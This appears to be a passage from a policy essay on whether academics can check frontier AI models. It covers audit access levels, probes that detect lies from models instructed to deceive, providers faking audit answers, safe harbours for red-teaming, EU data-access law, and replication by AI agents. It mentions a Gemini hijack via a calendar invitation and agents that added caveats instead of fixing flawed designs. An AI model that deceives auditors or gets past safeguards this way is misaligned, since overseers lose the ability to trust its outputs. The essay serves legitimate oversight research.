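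A provider can easily supply a false yes or no, but it is much harder to supply a whole series of internal calculations that fits the auditor's question. The first layer probably helped because it retains the most information about what the model was actually asked. Even so, these gains bring the average only to about 0.69. That average includes audits with very little data, and results improved as the auditor got more questions, up to about 100 per model, but internal access clearly doesn't guarantee that an auditor will catch a provider that cheats.

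### Lies, and the exchange rate between resources

For the third task, the researchers used recorded replies from Mistral Small 3.1, Gemma 3, Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5, all of which anyone can download. Each model had been told either to be truthful or to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model had been told to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise answered correctly. The probe's input included the question and the reply but not the instructions.

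Most of the gain came from the hidden layer closest to the output, which raised the area under the curve by 0.13 on average. Each further layer added 0.01 or less. A probe 25 times larger gained at most 0.035 when trained on 3,000 replies.

| | No hidden layers | One hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 recorded replies | About 0.73 | 0.92 |
| 3,000 recorded replies | 0.90 | 0.98 |

The researchers describe an "exchange rate" between resources, meaning that two combinations can replace each other if they give equally good audits. Here, an auditor who saw no hidden layers but had 3,000 replies did almost as well as one who saw a single hidden layer and had 100 replies. If a provider refused internal access, 30 times as much data would nearly make up for it. The manipulation task had no exchange rate, because an auditor who saw only final answers learned nothing from any amount of data.

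A regulator could use such figures in negotiations. A provider that wants to protect its model's hidden layers might agree to free queries instead, which would help someone studying bias but would be useless to someone who suspects the provider of faking its answers.

The benefit of full access also differed between models. The probe scored 0.78 on Mistral and 0.91 on Gemma with only the text of the replies, and full access raised the score by 0.21 on Mistral but only 0.08 on Gemma. A rule that sets the right level of access for one model could be too strict or too lenient for another.

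The trained probes did worse when the researchers tested them on other kinds of lie, such as a model denying that it knows something. With full access and the most data, the average score fell from 0.99 on the kind of lie used in training to 0.67 on the new kinds. On one new kind, the probes for Llama and Mistral did no better than chance. Extra data usually made these results slightly worse, probably because the probes learned peculiarities of the lies in their training examples. An auditor with generous access, plenty of data and an excellent test score could therefore still miss kinds of lie that the probe was not trained on.

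### How far small classifiers can stand in for leading models

The classifiers in the first two tasks each took five inputs, had fewer than 1,000 parameters and learned from artificial data. The four language models are far more realistic, but the strongest closed models are much more capable than they are. A model told to lie may also differ internally from one that lies without being told to.

The researchers used models they had trained or downloaded because only those gave them every level of access they needed to compare. Outsiders can't check whether the same exchange rates hold for GPT or Claude unless OpenAI or Anthropic lets them repeat the experiment.

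None of the tasks involved looking for a dangerous ability. "Computing power" here meant the size of the auditor's probe, not the number of tokens the auditor lets a model use, which made a large difference in AISI's hacking tests. The lie detection results therefore don't show that testers in general can manage with little computing power.

A milder problem is that each point in the charts shows the best of the 64 runs on the test data, which inflates the score just as reporting the best of ten benchmark scores would. This applies to every combination, so the comparisons between them should be less affected than the scores themselves. The main pattern is also easy to explain, because data helps most when a model's outputs contain the answer, and access helps most when someone may have tampered with the outputs.

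### Terms of service and account bans

Researchers need permission to use even a good method, because providers' terms commonly forbid customers from bypassing safeguards or working out how a model is built. A safety researcher who tries to make a model explain how to produce a nerve agent sends the same messages as a criminal, so the provider may close the researcher's account.

Account closures have interrupted research. In January 2024, the film artist Reid Southen and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus reported in IEEE Spectrum that Midjourney's image generator could produce near-copies of scenes from well-known films. Midjourney banned Southen's account while they were doing this work.

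Southen then joined Shayne Longpre and other researchers in writing *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024). They asked providers to promise not to sue over good-faith research that follows accepted rules for reporting flaws (a legal safe harbor) and not to suspend accounts for it (a technical safe harbor). Researchers need both, because a promise not to sue doesn't help someone whose account is closed halfway through a study.

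To deal with criminals who claim to be researchers, the proposal suggested letting universities or other trusted bodies vouch for people in advance, or giving suspended researchers an independent appeal. Bans also do less to stop criminals than they seem to, because a criminal can open another account under a false name. Academics can't easily do the same because they have to work openly and publish their methods.

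Providers have adopted only parts of this. In 2025, OpenAI invited vetted researchers to try to defeat its safeguards on biology, with a prize of $25,000, but required them to sign a confidentiality agreement that limited their freedom to publish. In January 2026, HackerOne, a company that runs reward programmes for finding software flaws, issued a standard promise of protection for good-faith AI research. It protects researchers only if the company that controls the model adopts it. Stanford HAI found in 2025, after the original proposal but before HackerOne's text, that none of seven leading developers offered comprehensive protection.

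### A request to the US Copyright Office

American researchers also worried about copyright law. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works, including software. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions on the advice of the Copyright Office. An existing exemption protected some research into software security, and researchers asked for another to cover tests of AI models for bias and other harmful behaviour.

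The Librarian of Congress refused in October 2024. The Copyright Office accepted that the research was important but concluded that the obstacles came mainly from companies' control of their own platforms, not the ban on bypassing digital locks.

The decision was a smaller defeat for researchers than it appears, because it didn't make AI red-teaming illegal and an exemption would not have stopped a provider from closing an account. But it left researchers without a clear legal defence if a company accused them of breaking a digital lock, and a university's lawyers may advise against a project because of that doubt alone.

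### What the Code of Practice promises

The strongest protection so far is in the EU's Code of Practice. Providers that sign it promise to give enough independent evaluators free access to their most capable released models, including versions with the fewest safeguards. They also promise not to take "any legal or technical retaliation" against them for testing the models or publishing their findings.

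The promise applies only if evaluators do not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse personal data, endanger the public or use their findings as a threat. They must also follow the provider's procedure for reporting flaws, but the provider can't normally use that procedure to delay publication for more than 30 working days. This is much better for an academic than METR's terms at OpenAI, which let the company redact the report.

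However, it protects fewer people than a general safe harbour would. Each provider sets the criteria for admitting evaluators, so a professor who tests a model through an ordinary account may not qualify. "Sufficient" is also vague, and a provider that admitted five well-known institutes might argue that five were enough. The Code is voluntary, and Meta refused to sign it, though OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did.

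### A legal right to data

Another EU law, the Digital Services Act (DSA), gives researchers a right to data that doesn't depend on a company's promise. The DSA imposes extra duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, by Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, describes the two kinds of data researchers can request under Article 40. Researchers apply directly to the company for publicly accessible data, such as public posts, under Article 40(12). They apply to a national regulator for data that only the company holds, under Article 40(4). If the regulator approves, it requires the company to provide the data.

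Applicants for non-public data must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests and disclose their funding. They must show that they can keep the data secure and that they need all of it. Their work must concern "systemic risks" in the EU, such as harm to elections or children, and they must publish the results free of charge.

The European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act on 31 August 2026. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties this brings, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. Researchers therefore can't yet use Article 40 of the Act to demand data from OpenAI.

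From January, academic researchers could ask how ChatGPT selects, ranks and cites its sources, and whether OpenAI's measures against systemic risks work. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) describes this as a chance to study subjects such as elections, mental health and the survival of news publishers.

The designation rests on ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU, so it may not cover the many conversations that don't involve a web search. Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that the chat function might still count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI has to assess. If OpenAI disagrees, a researcher studying how ChatGPT talks to suicidal teenagers could face a long argument before seeing any data.

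Article 40 also concerns data, not access to the model itself. It would fit a request for records of which websites ChatGPT cited before an election, but probably not a request for the model's weights or a version without safeguards. The DSA is therefore more useful for studying how ChatGPT affects its users than for testing whether the underlying model could help with a cyberattack.

### Has anyone received the data?

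Researchers have been able to apply to regulators for non-public data since 28 October 2025. *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (European Commission, 2026) reports that regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026 and were still assessing them. The latest account, *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act in Search Engine Research* (Bruns, 2026), covers a conference talk given on 16 September by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS. It reports that no application had yet been approved.

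Nearly eleven months after the vetted access route opened, nobody seems to have obtained non-public data through it. Vermeulen and Lemoine wrote on 4 September that the campaign group AlgorithmWatch was already using vetted access to investigate Google's AI summaries. But AlgorithmWatch describes only making a request, in the first week of the new rules, to learn how many people still visit websites after a search.

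In *If at first you don't succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe how their team of two computer scientists and a lawyer applied for TikTok data on the first day. They wanted to study how paid influencers and live streams might have distorted Romania's 2024 presidential election. Two of the team had already taken part in a pilot project on how Article 40 should work.

The Irish regulator refused the application on 19 February 2026, after about 80 working days. The application failed on five of seven points, including independence from commercial interests and data security. The applicants worked full time at Dutch universities, but they had not proved that they were researchers because their documents were in a language the regulator doesn't officially use.

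Goanta and Iamnitchi largely blame themselves, because they treated the application like a grant bid when it was a legal procedure that a company could challenge in court. They now advise applicants to involve their university's lawyers, data protection officers and security staff from the start. The advice is sensible, but few researchers can easily call on all of these people, and those who can probably work at rich universities. A right that takes this much preparation to use won't produce the large and varied group of checkers that makes academics attractive for oversight.

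Even after approval, the company can ask the regulator to amend the request, go to mediation or appeal, according to the Irish law firm Matheson. A researcher who applied for OpenAI's data in early January 2027 and waited 80 working days would get a first decision in late April, when OpenAI might already have replaced the model that prompted the research question.

Delays should shrink somewhat as regulators publish guidance and applicants learn from early refusals. But Ireland's regulator will remain a bottleneck, since it handles most of the designated companies. The route to public data has produced more results because the Commission can punish companies that obstruct access. It has fined X and accepted commitments from the shopping site AliExpress.

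### Why providers refuse

Providers say they limit access because outsiders could leak trade secrets or users' personal information. Outsiders could also use a model's answers to train a rival model, a practice called distillation, or use a less protected version to plan an attack.

Distillation is a weak reason to refuse researchers black-box access. Anyone with a customer account can already collect a model's answers, so turning away a named researcher protects very little. Refusal is similarly ineffective against attempts to break safeguards or recover training data, which people have already made through ordinary programming interfaces. A provider could reasonably limit how many answers a research account collects, but this would hurt fairness audits most, because they depend above all on the number of questions asked.

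Protecting trade secrets is a better reason to restrict grey-box access. Researchers have used word probabilities to work out details of a commercial model's size and design. An evaluator who works with several companies might also unintentionally carry ideas from one to another.

White-box access also puts the public at risk. An evaluator who can retrain a model can remove its safeguards, and one who can examine its filters learns how to defeat them. If the weights or that knowledge leaked, the company could not undo the leak.

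The risk of a leak grows with the number of people who have access to a model's weights. As an invented example, suppose each of 50 university laboratories had a 1% chance of leaking the weights in a given year. If the chances were independent, there would be a 39% chance of at least one leak, compared with about 3% for three laboratories. This is a difficulty for the case for academics, because having many testers helps when they use ordinary accounts but makes a leak more likely when they hold the weights.

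### Secure rooms and sealed computers

Charnock and colleagues think providers can manage most of these risks. Evaluators can examine some of a model's internal signals through a special programming interface while the weights stay with the provider. Companies in other industries give auditors temporary accounts, limit them to the records they need and log what they open. For the most sensitive material, evaluators can work in a supervised room on the provider's premises.

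Fifty laboratories could take turns in one such room without creating 50 copies of the model. Academics would lose some independence, because the provider controls access to the room, sees who comes in and may record every question. Confidentiality agreements, another common safeguard, can prevent academics from publishing their most valuable findings.

Technical tools might reduce this conflict. A secure enclave is a sealed area of a computer where a provider's model and a researcher's test can run together without either side seeing the other's secrets. A zero-knowledge proof lets a provider prove that it ran a stated calculation on a particular model without revealing the weights. This could be especially useful against the substitution in the manipulation task, because the auditor could confirm that the reported answer was given to the question asked.

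Neither tool is ready for routine use on the largest models. Both need to become more efficient, and current enclaves require everyone involved to be online at the same time. For now, supervised rooms and restricted interfaces are more practical.

Providers also complain about the work involved. Someone has to screen the evaluators, set up their accounts and answer their questions, and the few employees who could do it well are busy. Common standards and a single contact person would help. Charnock and colleagues point out that companies already invite outside assessments that no law requires, and suggest that the benefits might outweigh the burden. This only partly follows, because a company may think a short black-box test is worth the trouble and still judge that a month of white-box testing is not.

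Some objections to academic access also look selective. According to Bruns, online platforms have opposed Article 40 by arguing that their data is too sensitive for academics to handle, while selling the same data to customers. AI providers are in a similar position when they sell a model to millions of people but forbid academics to test its safeguards. Their refusal to share weights is easier to defend, because they don't give those to anyone.

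### Models that outsiders can't use

Nearly all these rights and promises apply only after a provider has released its model. A safe harbour protects people who already have an account. The Code of Practice offers free access as part of monitoring after release, and Article 40 covers only services with tens of millions of users. If a provider keeps its strongest model for internal use, or offers it only to selected organisations, almost no academic can get access to it.

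If a model is unusually good at breaking into computers, the provider could prevent harm by giving it first to people who defend important systems. But the provider then chooses who examines the model as well as who benefits from it. The selected organisations may be customers who want to keep their access, and nobody outside the group can repeat their tests.

Academics are left with weaker substitutes. They can study open-weight models in full, but the lie detection results differed greatly even among four such models, so findings may not carry over to a closed model. They can also wait for a public version, but by then the provider may have added filters that hide what the underlying model can do. Charnock and colleagues warn that testing only the commercial product can't reliably measure the model's abilities.

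Academics who wait would also be too late to influence the decision to release the model. Neither a safe harbour nor a customer account would have let them test the internal OpenAI model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face.

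## Where academic research falls short as a check

A researcher with all the access described above could still publish too late to matter, test the model too weakly, study something else or get the answer wrong. These weaknesses count against premise 3, that academics have the skill, numbers and independence to check AI models. Better access wouldn't remove most of them.

### Papers about last year's models

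Academic papers on AI often describe models that others have already surpassed. *Frontier Lag*, an audit by David Gringras of Harvard and Misha Salahshoor, measures how far behind the papers are. They searched OpenAlex, a database of scholarly works, for papers from January 2022 to April 2026 that matched terms such as "ChatGPT" or "large language model". The search returned 112,303 records, and they kept the 18,574 that tested at least one named model on a practical task, such as diagnosing patients or writing code, and reported a numerical result.

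They rated the models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. The index fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The gap for each paper was:

gap = score of the best model available at the time − score of the best model in the paper

Across the 12,668 papers with enough information, the median gap between the models tested and the best model available was 10.45 points, about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. Only about 17% of the papers tested the best model available. The best models improved by about 12.5 points a year, but the models academics tested improved only about two-thirds as fast, so the gap grew by about 4 points a year.

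The median gap of 10.45 points depends heavily on a guess about when testing took place. Only 18.4% of the papers whose full text the researchers could analyse gave this date. For the others, the researchers assumed that testing happened 180 days before publication. When they assumed a full year instead, the median gap fell to 3.83 points.

In the 746 papers that gave a usable date and tested a model with a score, the median gap was 3.52 points, a third of the headline figure. One likely reason is that the 180-day rule assumes too short a delay between testing and publication. If a team tested the best model available in January 2025 and published a year later, the rule would date the test to July 2025 and count the team as behind a better model released in May. Researchers who record their dates may also be more careful and choose better models. The audit can't separate these explanations.

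Assuming a longer delay between testing and publication makes the researchers' choice of models look better, but it doesn't help anyone who reads the paper when it comes out. When Gringras and Salahshoor assumed no delay, they found a median gap of 14.84 points, which is roughly the gap on the day of publication. A regulator who relies on new papers is therefore reading about models well behind the best ones, even if the researchers chose sensibly when they ran their tests.

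The audit has other weaknesses. Many papers said only that they used "ChatGPT", which the researchers counted as the old GPT-3.5. A more generous reading lowered the median gap to 9.01 points. A language model sorted the papers, and people checked a sample. The median gap also varied by subject, from 3.09 points in scientific reasoning to 12.63 in education. Most of the papers come from fields such as medicine rather than AI safety, so the results may not apply to the academics a regulator would use.

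Research on older models can still be accurate, or as Gringras and Salahshoor put it, "distance from the frontier is not distance from truth". A finding that GPT-4 gives worse advice to one group of patients remains true of GPT-4, and hospitals may go on using an old model for years, as they did with Epic's first sepsis tool. How quickly a finding goes out of date depends on what it claims. If an old model could write working malware, its successors probably can too, unless the provider has added safeguards. But a finding that AI can't write malware may be wrong within months.

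Lag is therefore most dangerous in papers that report a weakness and generalise from it. An estimated 52.5% of the abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" or language models as a class, rather than about the models tested. The audit found no clear sign that researchers who report failures tend to use the weakest models.

Academics can also warn people before they publish. The team that took over Google's Gemini with a calendar invitation told Google about the attack six months before publishing its paper. A regulator with a channel for private reports would not have to wait for publication, but it would have to judge findings that had not been peer reviewed.

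### Four chips and no cloud budget

No university can afford to rebuild a leading model to see how the provider's choices affected it. Bengio and colleagues report that development costs have risen about 3.5-fold each year since 2020. If this continues, the largest training runs will cost more than $1 billion by 2027. An outsider may be able to show that a model deceives its users, but would struggle to show which training step caused the deception.

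Testing a finished model costs far less than training one, but many academics have very little to spend. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) cites a 2024 survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four graphics chips at a time, and 85% of respondents had no budget for cloud computing. Four chips may be enough to study a medium-sized open-weight model, but not to run the largest ones. They don't help with closed models, which researchers have to pay the provider to use.

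The gap between the richest departments and the rest is also widening. At US computing departments that award doctorates, 90th-percentile research spending rose from $28.5 million to $45.5 million in the most recent year covered, while spending at the 10th and 25th percentiles barely changed. In the 2025 fiscal year, the National Science Foundation, which funds much American research, made about 20% fewer new grants, even though its total funding held steady. It approved 19% of applications, down from 26%. The large number of academics is therefore a poor guide to how many could test a leading model.

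Public computing programmes are supposed to narrow this gap. The best known is the US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which began as a pilot in January 2024 and supported about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years. The pilot was due to expire in January 2026, but the NSF is now making it permanent (GovExec, 2026). In September the San Diego Supercomputer Center announced that it would run the new operations centre with a partner in Texas (Bruch, 2026, *Strengthening America’s AI Ecosystem*).

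The operations centre will receive up to $35 million over as many as five years, or about $7 million a year. Grantexec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* notes that this pays for management and coordination, not research or new machines. Bennet's *NSF Launches $100M Program to Expand Regional AI Research Infrastructure* (2026) reports that another NSF programme, worth $100 million, will start with ten regional computing hubs.

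These programmes will help, but mostly with general research. NAIRR's private partners include OpenAI and Microsoft, so a researcher who wants to test OpenAI's models could have to rely on OpenAI's donations. Well-resourced universities may also take most of the resources offered. Allen and Taufer report that researchers at the leading research universities used roughly three-quarters of the computing time on shared national systems from 2014 to 2023.

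Two studies suggest that computing power matters less than people think. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 6,517 papers and surveyed 229 lead researchers. It found that papers with more computing behind them tended to get more citations, but found no strong link between computing and whether the researchers worked in universities or industry. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026), a study of language-technology papers, reached the conclusion in its title. But citation counts don't measure whether someone can bring out a model's full hacking ability, so neither study answers the objection very well.

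Cost currently limits which questions academics can study, but many useful tests are cheap, and governments could easily pay for the expensive ones. By the earlier estimate, thorough hacking tests of ten models would cost less than a third of what the NAIRR operations centre will receive in an average year.

### Little reward for checking someone else's work

Academics have little incentive to repeat a provider's test to confirm the result. Journals and conferences prefer new findings, and universities promote people who publish them and win grants. Allen and Taufer argue that when promotion depends on funding, researchers may study "what is fundable rather than what they consider most important". They base this partly on their own experience and want surveys to measure how common the problem is.

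Some evidence suggests that AI safety researchers rarely check each other's work. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, examined ten papers and found none that cited an independent replication, audit or outside red-team study of its main claim. The sample is very small, and Navaie was the only person to assess it. Even allowing for sampling error, though, the true share of papers citing such a check is probably below about 28%. Nine of the ten discussed their limitations, so the researchers seem to have been candid about their work even though they cited no outside check of it.

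Academics don't have to study any particular model or risk, so some may go unstudied. Suppose 100 academics independently choose one model each to test, and each has a 1% chance of choosing a certain unpopular model. The chance that none of them chooses it is 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 37%. With 300 academics, the chance falls to about 5%, but asking one person to test that model would be much cheaper than tripling the number of researchers.

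Universities also lose skilled people. Staff interviewed for *Developing Strategies to Increase Capacity in AI Education* (2025) complained that industry often "poached" their technical support staff, sometimes leaving a whole department reliant on one person. Such losses make it harder to keep a cluster of chips running. These interviews aren't direct evidence about researchers, but the salaries at AI companies give researchers a strong reason to leave too.

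Some researchers who leave academia still help with oversight by joining regulators or state testing bodies, and universities keep training new researchers. But a three-year project to develop a test may fail if the only person who understands it leaves after two years.

The preference for new findings also has an advantage, because a serious flaw in a famous product is a new finding and may make the person who discovers it well known. Academics therefore have a much stronger incentive to search for unreported hazards than to confirm that a provider's published score is correct. A regulator that needs scores confirmed will probably have to pay for the work.

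### Nobody licenses a professor

A financial auditor needs a licence and can lose it, but anyone can publish a paper about an AI model. Academics can be mistaken, have undisclosed ties to a company, or release details that help criminals. A provider may reasonably ask why it should answer to people whom nobody holds accountable.

Mistakes in academic papers are common enough to matter. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) cites a long-running effort to reproduce 255 machine-learning papers without using their original code. The effort succeeded with only 162. The other 93 weren't necessarily wrong, since they may have left out details needed to reproduce them, but a regulator couldn't have relied on their written descriptions alone.

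Peer review, in which other researchers assess a paper before publication, catches only some errors. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes two experiments at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in which separate committees reviewed the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of decisions to accept or reject. If the conference had repeated the process, it would have rejected about half of the papers it accepted. NeurIPS also tells reviewers to examine a paper's core arguments but doesn't expect them to verify every line.

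*Frontier Lag* shows how hard careful research can be. Gringras and Salahshoor published their plan in advance, but their human coders agreed on which model was a paper's main one less often than the plan required. A mistake in checking the agreement rate hid the shortfall, so the researchers continued when they should have stopped. They disclosed the error and many other departures from the plan, so readers can judge how much they matter.

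Licensing would not necessarily work better, since Gujarat's certified auditors still filed many false readings. Academics without clients have less reason to misreport results, and other researchers can usually criticise their work in public.

A bad paper can get a provider fined only if a regulator accepts it, though it can still cause bad publicity or a fall in the provider's share price. The risk from dangerous findings is harder to dismiss, because nobody can take back a method for defeating a model's biological weapons safeguards once it is public. Before a regulator has academics do such work, it needs rules about who will see the results.

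### Two sentences in the methods section

Some of the problem with outdated or poorly described tests would be easy to fix. Gringras and Salahshoor propose a checklist called VERSIO-AI, whose 13 items cover matters such as the test date, the tools the model could use and the number of attempts. They would have journals reject a paper without review if it failed any of three items:

- The exact version of the model.
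- Whether the paper is making a claim about the best models available, typical products or one particular tier, and whether the tested model fits that claim.
- Whether the model's reasoning mode was on, if it had one.

Among papers on models with a reasoning mode, 21.2% report in the full text whether it was on. Only 1.2% of the papers that the researchers could assess disclosed every applicable setting on their list. Most papers would need only about two extra sentences to provide this information.

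Unreported settings matter because small losses multiply. If each of nine poor choices leaves a model with 95% of its previous performance, all nine together leave it with 0.95<sup>9</sup>, or 63%, of its original performance. Real settings can interact, so this is only an illustration, but it shows why a report that names only the model may be hard to interpret.

Journals with stricter rules seem to get better reporting. Ko and colleagues, whose work *Frontier Lag* discusses, found that about half of 159 medical papers in leading journals gave the date of the test, compared with 18.4% in the broader audit. But those journals may attract more careful researchers, so the comparison doesn't prove that the rules improved the reporting.

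VERSIO-AI is still a draft, and its two published versions differ on which missing items should lead to rejection. Only one includes the test date. The date seems essential for a regulator, because without it nobody can tell whether the researchers ignored a better model or tested before it existed.

A checklist can show that a test was weak but can't make it stronger. If a grant doesn't cover a new model, a researcher can test an old one, report doing so, and meet the standard while telling the regulator little about current risks. Gringras and Salahshoor therefore also want funders to pay for access to models.

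### What conferences could demand

Conferences have more influence than regulators over what academics disclose, because academics need to publish at them. NeurIPS introduced a reproducibility checklist in 2019, and other large AI conferences later did the same. Salunkhe and colleagues examined 687 papers from NeurIPS 2025. Code was available for about 77% of them, but everything needed to run the experiment, including the model's weights, was available for only 33%.

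Vishwarupe and colleagues want NeurIPS to apply their three levels of disclosure to safety claims about the most capable models. Researchers would also have to list each such claim, its scope and the evidence a reviewer would need. This could reduce careless publication, because researchers would have to consider the danger of each item before submitting it.

Navaie proposes a similar code with eight principles and a procedure for deciding whether a finding is too dangerous to release. The code would make research easier to audit, but it would not certify that any model is safe.

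Conference rules would constrain academics more than companies. A provider can publish a safety claim on its own website without submitting it to a conference, whereas an academic who did the same would get little credit. The rules would make academic evidence more reliable, but regulators would still need other powers over what providers publish.

### Paying for a second team

The simplest way to get more replication is to pay for it. A regulator would need to repeat only the studies whose findings might lead it to act.

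Suppose 10 of 100 models have a certain serious flaw. Academics test all 100, find the flaw in 6 of the 10, and wrongly report it in 9 of the other 90. Only 6 of their 15 reports, or 40%, are right. If a second team with the same accuracy independently tests only those 15 models, it will on average confirm 3.6 of the 6 correct reports and 0.9 of the 9 false ones. About 80% of the confirmed reports will then be right.

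The second team would also miss, on average, 2.4 of the 6 real flaws that the first team found. So a failed replication is a reason to find out why the two teams disagreed, not to discard the report. Replication helps less if both teams use the same faulty scoring software, because they will tend to make the same mistakes.

Teams that repeat a study need the same version of the model, which the provider may have withdrawn by then. They also need a reason to do the work well. An academic who receives a fee and a guaranteed publication regardless of the result would have less need for a surprising finding.

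### AI agents that repeat experiments

AI agents could make replication much cheaper. Salunkhe and colleagues tested this with *RECLAIM*, a benchmark of 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025. For each paper, they chose one important result, set in advance how closely an agent had to match it, and gave the agent the paper and whatever its authors had released. The agent had to install the software, fix errors, run the experiment and report what it found.

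Four agents attempted each paper once and reproduced the result in 73 of 400 attempts, or 18%. They did better when the original researchers had released more:

| What the original researchers released | Share of conference papers | Papers in the benchmark | Best agent's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code, data and model weights | 33% | 34 | 41% |
| Code, but no weights | 44% | 33 | 27% |
| No code | 13% | 33 | 15% |

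The other 10% of conference papers reported no experiments or relied on material that outsiders couldn't get.

The agents came close more often than the totals suggest. When they had code but no weights, the two best agents got at least a partial result for about two-thirds of the papers. Failed attempts used on average only 29% of their budget, so most didn't fail for lack of computing power. The most common mistake, made in 63 attempts, was writing the whole method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers.

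If an agent replicates a result, that is useful evidence that the result holds, but a failed attempt is almost no evidence that it is wrong, because agents failed on most papers even when everything they needed was available. For this reason, the organisers of another replication project, the ICML 2026 Open Reproductions challenge, checked every case in which an agent claimed to have disproved a paper.

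These agents were also weaker than the best models of the time. Three of the four ran on open-weight models, and none used a leading model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so the success rates probably understate what agents can do. Even the largest computing budget was only 96 hours on an advanced chip, worth $192 at the researchers' rate, plus the cost of running the agent.

Training can also help AI agents replicate research with little computing power. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Falck, Sabri and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent called Faraday, which was trained to recreate charts from scientific papers without seeing the originals. It had one hour and a seventh of a chip for each task, so it often had to design a smaller version of the experiment. An automated judge scored it above both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 73% of machine-learning tasks and 60% of tasks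 from other sciences that it had not trained on. Its average lead on the tasks from other sciences was modest, at 6% over Claude and 8% over GPT-5.5.

Agents have had more trouble with open-ended research. Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the central questions from two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the papers' original authors firmly rejected both results. The agents had tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets, and when automated reviewers criticised the design, the agents added caveats instead of changing it. Two papers are a tiny sample, the authors knew an AI had done the work, and newer models may do better. Still, the result suggests that agents will help confirm known results sooner than they help find hazards nobody has described.

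*RECLAIM* also left out papers that needed paid access to a company's model, so it doesn't show that agents can repeat a test of GPT or Claude, as a check on their providers would require. Providers' safety reports rarely come with code or weights, and the agents did worst on papers without code. For now, agents are better suited to checking academics, which would help address the complaint that nobody holds academics to account.

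### A new dependence on providers

Research teams that use commercial agents may come to rely on the companies they are meant to check. Faraday, for example, runs on an open-weight model with only 27 billion parameters, but it uses OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to write code. GPT-5.5 also judges Faraday's work, Anthropic's Claude writes the marking criteria, and Google's Gemini helped create the tasks. If OpenAI closed the team's account or changed the model, the team would have to rebuild the system or test it again.

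A provider's model could also be a biased judge, as GPT-5.6 Sol often was when it analysed agents' records for METR. A university that used Claude to assess a claim by Anthropic would have similar reason to worry about bias, even if Anthropic had done nothing to cause it. Using several models as judges helps only if they don't all make the same mistake, and *Frontier Lag* warns that models from different companies can share weaknesses.

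Open-weight models solve part of this problem. The strongest agent in *RECLAIM* used DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which ran on the researchers' own cluster. DeepSeek can't take back a copy that a university has downloaded or see what the university does with it.

The researchers still used Claude Sonnet 5 to grade every attempt. To check its grades, human graders scored the 396 attempts that had started, without seeing Claude's scores. Claude and the human graders agreed fairly well on which attempts had succeeded, with a score of 0.82 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. In a larger programme, grading every attempt by hand would remove much of the saving. People could instead regrade a random fifth of the results, as the colleges in Gujarat did when they repeated a fifth of the auditors' readings. They could then compare the AI grader's errors on its own provider's models with its errors on other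 providers' models.

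## Ways of dividing the work between regulators and academics

Someone has to find a problem in a model, someone has to confirm it, and someone with legal power has to make the provider fix it. It helps if different people find the problem and confirm it, because a team that has spent months on a discovery wants it to be right.

| Arrangement | Who finds the problem | Who confirms it | Who can compel a remedy |
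|---|---|---|---|
| Expert panel, such as the EU's | Panel members, or researchers whose work they read | The regulator | The regulator |
| Shared channel for reporting flaws | Anyone who uses the model | The provider or a coordinating centre | Nobody, unless a regulator also gets the report |
| Public contracts for universities | A university team | A second team | The regulator, if it has the legal power |
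| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders working inside the provider | Often nobody, since few others have the access | A regulator, if evaluators may report to it |
| Licensed private verifiers | The verifier | The agency that licenses it | The agency |

### Who sits on the EU's Scientific Panel

The European Commission appointed the Scientific Panel's 60 members on 1 June 2026. It says most of them work in academia and the others work for public bodies, independent research organisations or civil society. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs the panel and Nicolas Moës is vice-chair. The members include Yoshua Bengio, who led the *International AI Safety Report*, and Miles Brundage, who co-wrote *Frontier AI Auditing*.

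The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) reserves at least four-fifths of the places on the panel for nationals of the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, with no more than three from any one country. Eleven of the current members come from other countries. The panel can therefore include people like Bengio, a Canadian, whom the AI Office couldn't hire because its staff must be EU citizens.

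Members of the European Commission's scientific panel can't work for an AI provider, or have a contract with one that could affect their independence, during their two-year term. The Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025) also required applicants to declare jobs, consultancies and research support from the previous five years, including support that went to their university or laboratory. The Commission publishes members' declarations.

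A declared tie doesn't automatically disqualify anyone. Banning everyone with a tie would probably exclude many of the people who know most about testing models. For example, Marius Hobbhahn co-founded Apollo Research, which tests models under agreements with providers. A member in that position would have good reason to stand aside when the panel considers one of those providers.

Members must keep what they learn confidential, and they can't delegate their work. A professor therefore can't hand a task to doctoral students, who do much of the practical work in many university laboratories.

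### What 20 members can ask for, and what 31 can do

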